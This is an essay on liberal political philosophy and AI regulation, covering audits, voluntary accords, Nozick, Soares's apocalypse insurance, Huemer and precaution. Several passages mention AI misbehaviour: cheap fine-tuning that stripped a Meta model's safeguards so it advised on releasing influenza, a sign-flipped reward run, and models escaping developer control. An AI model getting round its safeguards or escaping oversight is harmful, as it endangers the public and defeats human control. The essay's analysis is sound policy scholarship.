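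The cost of audits also matters. Mill says of taxes designed to discourage drinking that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who can't afford the higher price. A $5 million audit would be 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and its customers would hardly notice. The same audit might close a start-up, leaving its customers with fewer products to choose from. Exempting small developers therefore protects buyers as well as firms, but it also exempts any small developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. How much harm audits prevent will depend on what the auditors get to see, and the first audits in Illinois are more than a year away.

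The White House has tried to get similar results by agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase quoted by *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), and leaves room for later federal legislation. The standards include protections against unintended access to systems, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

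An agreement of this kind raises fewer objections about liberty than a statute does, at least if the companies felt free to refuse. Mill held that people may settle by mutual agreement whatever concerns only themselves, and that they should generally keep such agreements. But the dangers here mostly threaten people who signed nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If a company cancels its audit in a bad year, the people it endangers have no way to enforce a voluntary accord. The harm principle would permit Congress to make the same commitments compulsory if they do enough good to justify the burden.

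### Dean Ball's exception for catastrophic misuse

Ball would have the state do much less than Mill's test permits. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay from May 2026, he opposes new laws on algorithmic discrimination, addictive design, pricing and misinformation. He also opposes pauses and bans on AI development, and taxes or regulations meant to protect jobs. He dislikes lawsuits, the usual alternative to regulation, and particularly objects to judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms.

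His one exception is for "extremely damaging events caused by human misuse or abuse" of advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He expects biological weapons to become a similar problem soon. He excludes scenarios in which an AI system itself sets out to kill or enslave people, because he is sceptical of them. SB 53 is broader here because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

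Ball gives four reasons for the exception:

- Catastrophes are very bad, and it would be better to have less death and destruction on a large scale.
- National defence is one of the main purposes of having a state at all, even for people who want a small one.
- Companies have too little incentive to prevent losses larger than they can pay for. If a criminal used one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which Ball valued at $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had compensated everyone.
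- National-security agencies will involve themselves with such powerful models whatever libertarians think, so people who distrust the state should help to define its role while they can.

The point about insolvency answers the case for relying on liability. In Ball's example, Anthropic could pay at most 16 cents for each dollar of damage, and once losses had passed $800 billion, further destruction would cost its owners nothing. Shavell's point about ability to pay applies here to every AI company, because none is rich enough to cover losses on this scale. Ball can consistently oppose new rules on hiring software and support rules on catastrophic misuse, since a software vendor can usually afford to compensate a rejected applicant. His trust in existing law to deal with smaller harms is harder to explain, because he thinks so little of how courts apply it.

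Ball's prediction about the security agencies is a different sort of reason, because it concerns what governments will do rather than what AI will do. It belongs to Mill's second step, the weighing of results. Ball fears that officials will seize control of advanced AI and keep it from the public. If a modest rule would prevent that, it may leave people freer than no rule. But people could use this argument to justify almost any rule by imagining a worse one. A modest rule also creates an office that a later government can enlarge. A reader commenting on Ball's essay raised this worry about a possible White House order on reviewing models before release. Ball's own answer, given only in outline, is to put private institutions between the state and the developers, so that officials have some control over the industry without running it.

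### When rights permit a ban on risk

None of this reasoning would satisfy someone who thinks that rights come before results. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a state limited to protecting rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he saw rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good it would do others. On this view, a developer could not justify killing one bystander by pointing to a thousand patients whom its model would cure.

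Risk is awkward for this view. Nearly everything people do has some chance of injuring someone, and Nozick admits that the natural-rights tradition has no principled way to say how small the chance must be. Instead of drawing a line, he sets out three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Society forbids it and punishes anyone who does it, even if they pay for the damage or do none.
2. Society allows it if the person who does it compensates everyone who actually gets hurt.
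3. Society allows it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, hurt or not.

Strict liability corresponds to the second option. Nozick asks why a society would go further and forbid an act whose victims will be fully compensated. Part of his answer is that people fear some harms even when they know they will be compensated. A man who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But if someone says he may break the man's own arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. Other people who know that the law permits such attacks will also be afraid, and no attacker will compensate them, because no particular attacker caused their fear.

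A second reason is fairness. Someone who injures first and pays afterwards only makes up the victim's loss, whereas the victim could have negotiated beforehand for a share of the gain. No payment can make up for some injuries, so a rule that allowed them only with compensation would in effect forbid them. Yet Nozick does not want to forbid every risk that others have not agreed to, because people would then face punishment for accidents, and it is often impossible to know in advance whose consent to ask for.

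Self-driving cars seem to suit a rule that allows the risk but requires compensation for harm. Their makers can't negotiate with every pedestrian, the danger to each one is small and familiar, and a large manufacturer can usually pay. A model that could help a stranger start a pandemic is a much better candidate for a ban. People would fear it even if they were promised compensation, many of the victims would be dead, and the developer could not afford to compensate the survivors.

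Nozick adds that the people a ban restricts are sometimes also owed compensation. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. This person might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anyone, nearly everybody else drives, and taxis are expensive. Those who gain safety from the ban should therefore compensate the epileptic for the disadvantage. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using an unusually dangerous process, because these activities are not a normal part of most people's lives.

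A company forbidden to train a dangerous model resembles the manufacturer. It can still sell safer models and has no claim to its lost profits. A customer might have a better claim. Suppose AI tools become as ordinary at work as cars are on the road, and an access rule bars a man with an old conviction for computer fraud from using them. He is more like the epileptic driver, and the public should help with the cost of working without them. Mill approved of special restrictions on a person who had once been violent when drunk, but didn't suggest that society owed that person anything in return.

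The duty to compensate also restrains regulators. If a ban would disadvantage the people it restricts more than it would benefit the people it protects, the protected group will be unwilling to pay enough compensation, so the ban will not go ahead.

### Warren's critique

Many libertarians think Nozick conceded too much. He used these principles to argue that a private protection agency could grow into a minimal state without violating anyone's rights. The agency would stop outsiders from using risky methods of private justice against its clients, and would compensate those outsiders by offering them its services. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that the principles fail. He builds on the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, who complained that "the sky is the limit" once fear of someone's risky activities can justify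 force.

Warren notes that Nozick's agency may forbid methods it has too little information about, as well as those it knows to be risky. A similar rule for AI would let officials forbid any new model, since nobody has full information about a model before people start using it. Howell's complaint about ignorant regulators applies here too, but under this rule their ignorance would also increase their power.

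Warren would replace Nozick's principle with one that lets people defend themselves once someone begins an aggressive action. An armed robber trying to enter a house has begun such an action, but known robbers meeting for pizza have not, even though their meeting may well make a robbery more likely. Warren doesn't want to define aggression by any threshold of probability.

The distinction works well enough for misuse. A person who sets out to release a pathogen with a model's help has begun an act of aggression, and so has a scientist who builds a machine in order to destroy the world. But a company that trains a powerful model carelessly intends no harm. Warren concedes in a footnote that his approach would "not obviously handle" bans on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. This gap is serious because reckless AI development resembles a dangerous experiment more than a burglary.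 A libertarian who wants to stop it before an accident needs a principle closer to Nozick's, with some safeguard against using ignorance as a reason to forbid everything.

### Paying everyone in advance

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, proposed what amounts to Nozick's third option. One of his examples is a factory whose lead dust threatens the health of a neighbour's child. Most libertarians would agree that the owner should pay for the damage. But if the damage exceeds what the owner has, the neighbours bear the rest and in effect subsidise the factory.

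Insurance ordinarily lets firms cover damage greater than their wealth. If a hundred firms each have a 1% chance of doing damage worth ten times what they own, on average one of them will do so, and each firm could cover its share of the expected loss with a tenth of its wealth. But insurance against the end of the world would cost almost nothing, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay everyone they endanger in advance, in exchange for being allowed to take the risk. Reckless developers would pay more. One commenter objected that a scheme that pays out in advance isn't insurance.

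Nozick considered compensating people for the risk of death by letting them sell, while alive, their estates' right to any payment if they were killed. This could work for plane crashes but not for human extinction, because nobody would buy a claim that no one would be left to collect.

Soares does not expect any government to adopt his scheme, and in practice he calls for a worldwide, state-enforced shutdown of AI development. He uses the scheme to argue that libertarians can object to reckless AI development without giving up any of their principles. In his view, a developer commits a kind of theft if it keeps the profits when things go well and leaves everyone else with the losses when they don't. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a related scheme that relies on liability for smaller accidents instead.

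Commenters soon asked how anyone would set the price. One of them tried to calculate it from a forecast that AI had a 0.38% chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100. The commenter valued the world at 20 times its annual output, which was then about $105 trillion, and divided the payment into 77 equal yearly instalments:

$105 trillion × 20 × 0.0038 ÷ 77 ≈ $104 billion a year

The arithmetic is correct and matches the commenter's figure of about $100 billion. But the 0.38% forecast comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT, and is too old to serve as an estimate of the risk today. With a probability of 10%, the same formula gives $2.7 trillion a year.

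The commenter also called the valuation a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. Spread over eight billion people, it comes to about $260,000 each, whereas American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Using $10 million would raise the bill to about $4 trillion a year, even at 0.38%. The equal instalments are also a problem because they come to about $13 per person per year, so if the catastrophe arrived after ten years, each victim would have received only $130. Under Soares's own rule, developers would have to pay for each year's danger before that year began.

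Soares suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help to find the right probability. But nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction. Traders could pay the pessimist now, to be repaid with interest if the world survives, but the price would then partly reflect how much they trusted each other to repay decades later. A more persuasive reply is that uncertainty about the right figure is no reason to charge nothing, since courts already award damages for lost limbs and lives without general agreement about what they are worth. However, courts know that the injury happened, and nobody setting this charge could know that it would.

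Other commenters worried about the official who would set the charge. One argued that a hardline libertarian would see the scheme as punishing people for harm that somebody expects them to cause, with a lawmaker free to decide how much. Another warned that anyone who wants to restrict liberty can make up an externality, and gave examples including hamburgers, because of climate change, and gay sex, because God might send a hurricane. Defenders of Soares replied that it is legitimate to charge for real effects such as climate change, while the hurricane argument rests on a false claim about cause and effect. This reply helps Soares less than it seems to, because whether AI could destroy humanity is also a dispute about cause and effect, and many people, including Ball, doubt that it could.

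One proposed solution is to rely on evaluators with a proven record of condemning dangerous projects and approving ones that later ran safely. A person who discovered a nuclear reactor next door could check whether the evaluators had approved it before trying to shut it down. Such evaluators would do much the same job as Illinois's auditors or Ball's private institutions, so the rights-based argument may need some of the same institutions as Mill's. But evaluators would struggle to build a record of predicting a disaster that has never happened.

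The most difficult objection is that some people would refuse any payment. One commenter would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any amount if they already had $50 million. Because developers endanger everybody at once, one such person would be enough to stop them. Another commenter suggested replacing cash with a better chance of living for a thousand years. Some people would surely refuse that too, and young children cannot consent.

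Nozick's definition of full compensation requires only that the payment leave people no worse off than they would otherwise have been, whether or not they agree to it. Warren replies that libertarians have no good account of a just price apart from what people freely accept in a market. He also finds it odd that Nozick can describe as just an offer that the other person has clearly refused. Warren is writing about the outsiders whom the protection agency restricts, but the same difficulty arises for people whom an AI company endangers. If all of them must agree, apocalypse insurance is effectively a ban, and otherwise somebody has to decide what their lives are worth and impose that figure on them.

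### Where the two arguments disagree

Suppose a new model would probably lead to cures for several cancers but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a deadly pandemic. Under Mill's argument, a legislature could weigh the cures against the danger and perhaps permit the model with precautions. The people at risk would have no veto and no claim to payment in advance. Under the rights-based argument, the cures alone cannot justify the danger, and the people at risk must agree to it or at least be paid a fair price.

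A commenter raised this difference with Soares, noting that his scheme might ban a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. The commenter also saw a loophole in letting developers pay with a share of the wealth they hoped to create, since a company that had planned to keep 10% of the universe could offer to keep 9% instead and carry on as before. Soares accepted that the proposal was underspecified, and maintained only that risking other people's lives without being able to cover the loss is an indirect form of theft.

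For milder rules the positions reverse, and the rights-based argument justifies less regulation than Mill's. Mill can justify requiring an honest customer to show identification because the rule does some good and burdens her little. But she has violated nobody's rights, so a strict believer in rights needs a further reason to compel her. Warren would presumably object unless she had begun some aggressive action. The same applies to requiring a developer of harmless models to publish a safety framework. Mill's argument therefore supports many mild rules and few bans, whereas Soares's would make developers pay an enormous sum or stop.

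The two arguments also differ on who should receive the money. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the people it endangered get none of it. Mill would accept this if the penalty makes developers more careful. Soares would say the developer still owes a payment to everyone it put at risk.

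## The case that the harm principle is the wrong test

Mill's followers and believers in natural rights disagree about which AI rules are justified, but both start by presuming that people should be free unless they endanger others. Some critics think this is the wrong place to start. One fears that a free society cannot survive advanced technology, and another worries that claims about harm no longer settle disputes. Several legal scholars argue that the dangers of AI come from the technology as a whole, so the state should not wait to see whose conduct causes harm.

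### Huemer's argument for surveillance

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, describes an argument against liberty that he cannot answer. Freedom has always allowed some crime, he says, but this was a price worth paying because a lone criminal could do only so much damage. The worst terrorists have killed thousands, and anyone who wanted to kill more than that needed a government. He expects this to change, for the following reasons:

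1. Technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. A device that let an amateur design the perfect kitten would also let him design a virus that spread like Covid-19 and killed like AIDS.
2. If this trend continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply.
3. Among eight billion people, at least one will want to. Law and moral education make murder rare, but they would have to prevent this crime every time.
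4. Bans on particular technologies have worked so far because there are few as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In future there may be many, and nobody can foresee every way of destroying the world.
5. Defences have the same problem, and it is usually cheaper to destroy things than to protect them. When the Soviet Union considered a missile shield, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara said the United States would simply build more missiles, and the Soviets gave up the idea.

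The remaining option is to watch everyone all the time, especially government officials, so that others can step in when someone starts to destroy the world. Huemer doesn't want this. He ends his list of solutions with "A better alternative", leaves it blank, and asks his readers to fill it in.

He also explains why even a tiny risk of extinction should matter. If humanity lasts another million years, with a population of eight billion and an average life of 80 years, the number of future lives is

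8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion

A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would laugh at anyone who worried about such odds.

AI provides some evidence for the first step. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2023 experiment on a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model refused to help a user who wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. After researchers spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues add that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

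Huemer's argument is a problem for the harm principle whichever way a liberal applies it. If the principle forbids the state to watch billions of people who have done nothing wrong, it stops the state from doing enough to keep them alive. If the principle allows this surveillance because the purpose is to prevent harm, it protects very little liberty.

Several readers replied that states also cause catastrophes. One pointed out that control of a state has historically been the best means of ruining whole peoples, so a state strong enough to watch everyone would be an existential risk too. Huemer agreed that states are dangerous but thought individuals would be worse. He was nearly certain that humanity would be gone within a year if anyone could destroy it, but thought it would last far longer if only the largest governments could, because almost everyone in a large group wants to survive.

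Huemer's answer assumes that governments decide as groups, yet he complains in his essay that an American president may launch a nuclear first strike at any time and for any reason. His answer also deals only with extinction, but a surveillance state could keep humanity alive and still imprison or kill millions of people.

The figure of 100 million lives depends on counting people who do not exist yet. The harm principle protects other people, and it is doubtful that anyone harms a person who is never born. If only the eight billion living people count, the same one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is serious but hardly justifies permanent surveillance of everyone.

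Counting future people also increases the harm surveillance would do, because they would have to live under it, as a reader called Yujiri noted. If surveillance halved the value of every future life, the loss would equal 50 trillion lives. On those figures, even surveillance that removed the danger completely would be worthwhile only if a free society had more than a 50% chance of destroying itself.

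Huemer, however, puts the chance close to 100% once the technology exists, and in that case the eight billion people already alive are reason enough to act. Liberals therefore need to dispute his prediction as well as his arithmetic. One commenter doubted that any technology would go from harmless to world-ending overnight, and expected smaller disasters, such as an attack on the internet or the financial markets, to give some warning. The commenter also pointed out that Huemer had argued in an earlier book that defence is cheaper than attack, and Huemer did not respond.

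Others suggested milder measures. The state could strictly control the most dangerous technologies and leave everything else alone, much as Ball proposes for catastrophic misuse of AI. Or it could make sellers heavily liable for what buyers do, so that sellers would check their customers carefully. Huemer's worry that nobody can foresee every danger still applies, but a legislature could extend its controls as warnings arrived. Huemer and his critics disagree mainly about whether it would get enough warning.

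### Harcourt's argument that everyone claims harm

In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to shut down their liquor stores and bars. Mayor Richard Daley said that people were voting for home values, children and quality of life, and denied that anyone was trying to impose prohibition. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, argues that such reasons had become the usual way to defend laws that people once defended on moral grounds.

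Politicians wanted to close gay bathhouses because of AIDS. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon wanted to regulate pornography because it harmed women. The judge who struck down her proposed law accepted that it did, but said this only showed how powerful pornography was as speech. Campaigners for legal marijuana once called its use a victimless crime, but by the 1990s they were talking about the harm done by the war on drugs.

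Harcourt argues that the harm principle was only ever a threshold, like the first step of Mill's test. Once both sides of every dispute can point to a serious harm, every proposal crosses the threshold. People must then compare different kinds and amounts of harm, and the principle does not tell them how. Feinberg added some guidance about minor, improbable and combined harms, but he accepted that legislators must in the end rely on their own fallible judgment about which interests matter more.

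A stricter definition of harm might restore the threshold, but one is hard to find. Holtug (2002) argues in *The harm principle* that the principle protects too little liberty if any bad effect on a person counts as harm, and that no definition based on people's welfare makes the principle plausible.

Disputes about AI often follow Harcourt's pattern. With the AI agent that orders drugs for hospitals, supporters and opponents of a licence can both point to patients who would be hurt, so the harm threshold cannot settle the dispute.

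A liberal can reply that the principle still excludes some reasons for coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* mentions a similar proposal, that the law should set aside certain kinds of moral reasons even when they are valid. Edwards points out that there are many harm principles and that many objections apply only to some of them. Harcourt's objection is strongest against a principle that merely divides activities into harmful and harmless ones. Mill's version limits the purposes of coercion, so it still forbids a legislator to ban AI companions for adults on the ground that they are bad for the user or that loving a machine is degrading.

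People still offer reasons of this kind. In 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's new Council on AI Ethics, made up mostly of social conservatives, published a founding document that cites the bioethicist Leon Kass on the "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that ordinary people's gut reactions are a good starting point for ethics. Compact observes that the document's arguments could easily support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Under the harm principle, repugnance might be a reason to look for harm, but it could not justify a ban by itself.

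A politician who finds AI companions disgusting can talk about falling birth rates instead, as Daley talked about home values. That still improves the argument, because researchers can check a claim about birth rates but not one about degradation. Where both sides have good evidence, Harcourt is right that the principle gives no way to choose between them. Mill never expected it to, which is why he added a second step. Harcourt sees "no reason for despair", because paying attention to harm on every side may lead to better-informed decisions.

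### Regulating AI as a technology

Harcourt was writing about particular activities, such as running a bar. Arbel and colleagues, American law professors, think regulating AI only activity by activity is a mistake. They want the state to oversee research, design, training and testing, as well as uses such as deciding who gets a loan.

Critics of the harm principle argue that some of the dangers are inherent in the technology. A system that can work out private facts from people's phone records, for example, threatens privacy wherever anyone runs it. Separate laws against each danger would take too long and leave gaps. Officials cannot track every copy of a general-purpose model (people downloaded one older language model, BERT, 38 million times in February 2024). General oversight might also catch dangers that no legislator has thought of.

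An accident at OpenAI illustrates why Arbel and colleagues want oversight to begin so early. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward in a training run, so the model learned to produce whatever human raters liked least. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think this should count as a major accident, although there is no sign that it hurt anyone.

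One proposal is that firms might need a licence before developing a new AI system or using one in a new context. To get it, a firm might have to show that the system was safe, accurate and free of discrimination. This would shift the burden of proof from the state, where liberals place it, to the firm.

Arbel and colleagues defend this with maximin, the rule that people facing an uncertain future should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose that leaving AI alone would produce a gain of 100 if things went well and a loss of 1,000 if they went badly, while licensing would produce a gain of 60 or a loss of 10. Maximin favours licensing because its worst case is a loss of 10 rather than 1,000. This would hold even if the chance of the bad outcome were one in a million, since the rule ignores probabilities. Someone who compared average results would choose licensing only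 if that chance were above about 4%.

They expect the objection that caution would sacrifice enormous benefits. They answer that regulation is not a ban, that human existence is already too valuable to gamble for something better, and that later generations can speed up development if they judge it safe. The government could also relax the rules if an asteroid or a deadly pandemic meant that powerful AI was urgently needed.

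### A duty to regulate under international law

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. It relies on the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to the environment. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" during climate negotiations in 1991, to explain why small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence.

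Treaties and courts have since extended precaution to chemicals, food safety and public health. Druzin and colleagues conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law, and that it covers AI because experts disagree about whether the threat is real. They combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties, which they read as requiring governments to refrain from killing people and to protect them from such threats.

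How much the precautionary principle requires is unsettled. The strongest reading would require AI developers to prove that their products were safe before selling them. A weaker reading lets states restrict an uncertain danger but doesn't oblige them to. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2009 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights used the principle in ruling against Romania for failing to assess industrial risks properly. But they report that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat it as reversing the burden of proof. The duty they describe is therefore more a proposal for developing the law than a settled part of it. Even if courts accepted the duty, a classical liberal could still think the law mistaken.

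### The liberal case against precaution

One objection is that precaution can also harm people. Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward's Epistemology* (2026) gives the example of Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to provide beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months. The article says repeated tests found the rice safe, and blames Asian regulators for delaying or blocking it under pressure from environmental groups that invoked precaution. A licensing requirement for AI could do similar harm if it delayed a system that would have found a new medicine.

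The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalizes this argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He says that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who had to avoid every uncertain danger could neither approve Golden Rice nor ban it. Sunstein objects to precaution as a general rule, but he accepts it against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

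Liberals also object to the burden of proof. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) complains that precaution treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". A Hawaii bill quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* would do this by making innovators show that their AI does no harm. No developer could show this for every use of a general-purpose model, just as no manufacturer could show it for a kitchen knife.

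Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, would ask what a risk comes from and whether the proposed rule targets it. If the danger is criminals cloning voices to commit fraud, the state can act against fraudsters and careless cloning services without licensing every AI system. But this approach doesn't always favour the liberal side. If a model can help almost anyone make a pathogen, the risk comes from the model itself, so a rule about the model is well targeted.

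Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rely mainly on the general law of contract, injury and crime, because fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses. Like Howell, he warns that special rules favour large firms. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

Dickinson also describes how American rule-making has acquired so many procedures that agencies avoid updating their rules. This is a serious problem for Arbel and colleagues, who assume that officials could relax a licensing system in an emergency and adapt it to new dangers. General law avoids this problem but cannot make an insolvent developer pay for a catastrophe.

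McGinnis (2022), in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, shares Howell's view that regulators know too little. He would have them wait because they cannot tell which lines of research threaten humanity. A writer for Lawfare, a website on law and security, replies that regulators have often faced risks they could not measure, and that waiting for precise figures is something "only the most radical libertarian could approve". McGinnis's argument is stronger against licensing all AI research than against requiring developers to report incidents, because those reports would help supply the knowledge he wants regulators to wait for.

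### A contradiction in classical liberalism

Compact argues that AI has exposed a contradiction in classical liberalism. Classical liberals usually want the state to leave industry alone because they believe competition makes everyone richer and intervention leads towards tyranny. But leaders of the AI industry say their technology may create a "permanent underclass" in need of a guaranteed income. Many of them have also absorbed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world. If they are right, leaving them alone would let them remake the world from the top down, which is what classical liberals warn against.

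Ball replied that he does not expect a singleton. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which most people did not choose but which still left the world better off. He conceded that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

Other supporters of free markets are divided. In the summer of 2026, the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok and the historian Niall Ferguson joined left-leaning economists in signing the letter "We Must Act Now", which warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The free-market Foundation for Economic Education published a reply, *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026).

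The contradiction depends on the industry's forecasts, which a classical liberal may doubt. It also challenges trust in markets more than it challenges the harm principle. Mill's rule limits power over people no matter who exercises it, so a company that came to govern the world without consent would violate it as surely as a state would. A classical liberal who thought this likely could support restricting the company to prevent harm to others, but would have to stop assuming that governments are the main threat to liberty.

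## How probable must a harm be before restriction is justified?

In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Joseph Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who points a revolver at her sleeping housemate and plays one round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and she never does it again. Suppose the housemate never finds out. The shooter plainly did something wrong, and anyone who saw her could rightly have knocked the gun out of her hand, but it is less clear that she harmed anybody.

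AI raises the same question on a larger scale. If a company trains a system that could have escaped human control but didn't, the people it endangered are no worse off afterward. A principle that permits coercion only to prevent harm needs a way to handle such cases. Experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is.

### Whether risk is itself a harm

Bowen uses a common definition of harm: an event harms a person if it leaves her wellbeing lower than it would otherwise have been. If the housemate heard about the game and moved out in terror, the terror and the move would be harms. But they would come from learning about the risk, and the shooter would have acted just as wrongly if her housemate had slept through the game and never found out.

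Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that the risk was a harm in itself, because people want not to be in danger and a person's life goes worse when someone frustrates her desires. Bowen replies that this desire matters only because of another one. He borrows the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. If it snows and Dan stays at home, the snow does him no good, although he got what he wanted. Likewise, the housemate wants to be out of danger because she doesn't want to be shot, and she wasn't shot. Mill might well have agreed, since a classical utilitarian, according to The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, sees no harm in a frustrated desire if the person never learns of it. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire view but concedes that most writers reject it.

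In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), John Oberdiek argues instead that imposing a risk on someone can reduce their autonomy. Laying a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there, even if nobody steps in it, and he thinks risk removes options from a person's future in the same way. He admits that not every risk does this, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to his own life in the city. Bowen adds that a baby has no autonomy to lose, yet playing roulette on a baby is no better than playing it on an adult.

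A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, asks what the victim has lost once the danger is over, since all her options are open again. A second contributor compares two threats to a man in a chair. A gun aimed at the chair takes away only the option of staying put, while a device that will kill him if he moves takes away every other option. Oberdiek's theory seems to imply that the device is far worse, but if the man plans to sit there all evening, the gun is the greater danger.

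Bowen's best argument applies to any theory that treats risk as a harm. Suppose someone exposes Ann to a 50% chance of an electric shock and Ben to a 25% chance, and both get the shock. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm, and each risk counts in proportion to its probability, then Ann has suffered 150 units and Ben 125, although both got the same shock. Finkelstein suggests that the harm of the risk becomes part of the harm of the shock, so that each ends up with 100. But Ann had already suffered 50 units before the shock and Ben 25, so this has the implausible implication that the same shock harmed her by 50 and him by 75.

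Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, takes a middle position. She argues that imposing a risk on someone intentionally and without their consent can itself harm them, because it denies their moral status and so sets back their interest in dignity. This might cover the roulette player, but it would not cover a merely careless AI company, which isn't trying to endanger anyone.

Mill's principle can justify restricting risky conduct whether or not risk is itself a harm. He accepts "probability of damage" as a ground for interference, and asks whether the purpose of coercion is to prevent harm. Taking the revolver away prevents a possible death, so it has the right purpose even if the shooter has harmed nobody yet. The debate matters more if the state may restrict only conduct that is itself harmful, which is how Bowen reads Mill. Even then, Bowen thinks people may have rights against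 risks that do them no harm. He compares a ball at the bottom of a hole with one balanced on the tip of a cone. The second ball could easily fall, even though it hasn't, and people may have a right not to be put in a similarly precarious position.

The debate also matters to anyone who would rely on liability alone. Negligence law gives no remedy for mere exposure to risk, a rule that *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) proposes to change. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), Barbara Fried thinks that people who study only lawsuits come to see this rule as a moral truth. Lawsuits come after injuries because plaintiffs want compensation, but the rest of the law regularly acts earlier, for instance by punishing drunk drivers who get home safely.

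Fried argues more generally that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the result. She imagines a vaccine against AIDS that saves thousands of lives in its first year and kills one person. A court could order the company to compensate the family. But if the court said that the company should never have sold the vaccine because someone died, the company would not know whether to keep selling it. Whoever decides what to permit has to rely on expected results, because the actual results are not yet known.

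There is still a case for waiting until harm occurs. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, whom Fried quotes, defend the harm requirement as "a kind of buffer zone for free action". Most people drive carelessly now and then, and they would have much less freedom if they could be taken to court for every lapse. This is a good reason to tolerate small risks, but a weaker reason to tolerate large ones.

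### Where to draw the line

If the state may act against risks, it needs a way to decide which ones. A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid driving and flying, since a car can hit a pedestrian and a plane can fall on a house, and even making toast, which might start a fire that kills a neighbour. A right against only those risks above a certain probability avoids this, but Nozick found no principled way to set the threshold, and nobody can explain why it should be one in 100,000 rather than one in 90,000.

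A probability cut-off can be worse than arbitrary, because it can permit acts that seem clearly wrong. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith supposes that imposing a risk of death below one in 500,000 violates no right. A man puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at a stranger's head. The chance of death is one in 600,000, so under this cut-off he has violated no right.

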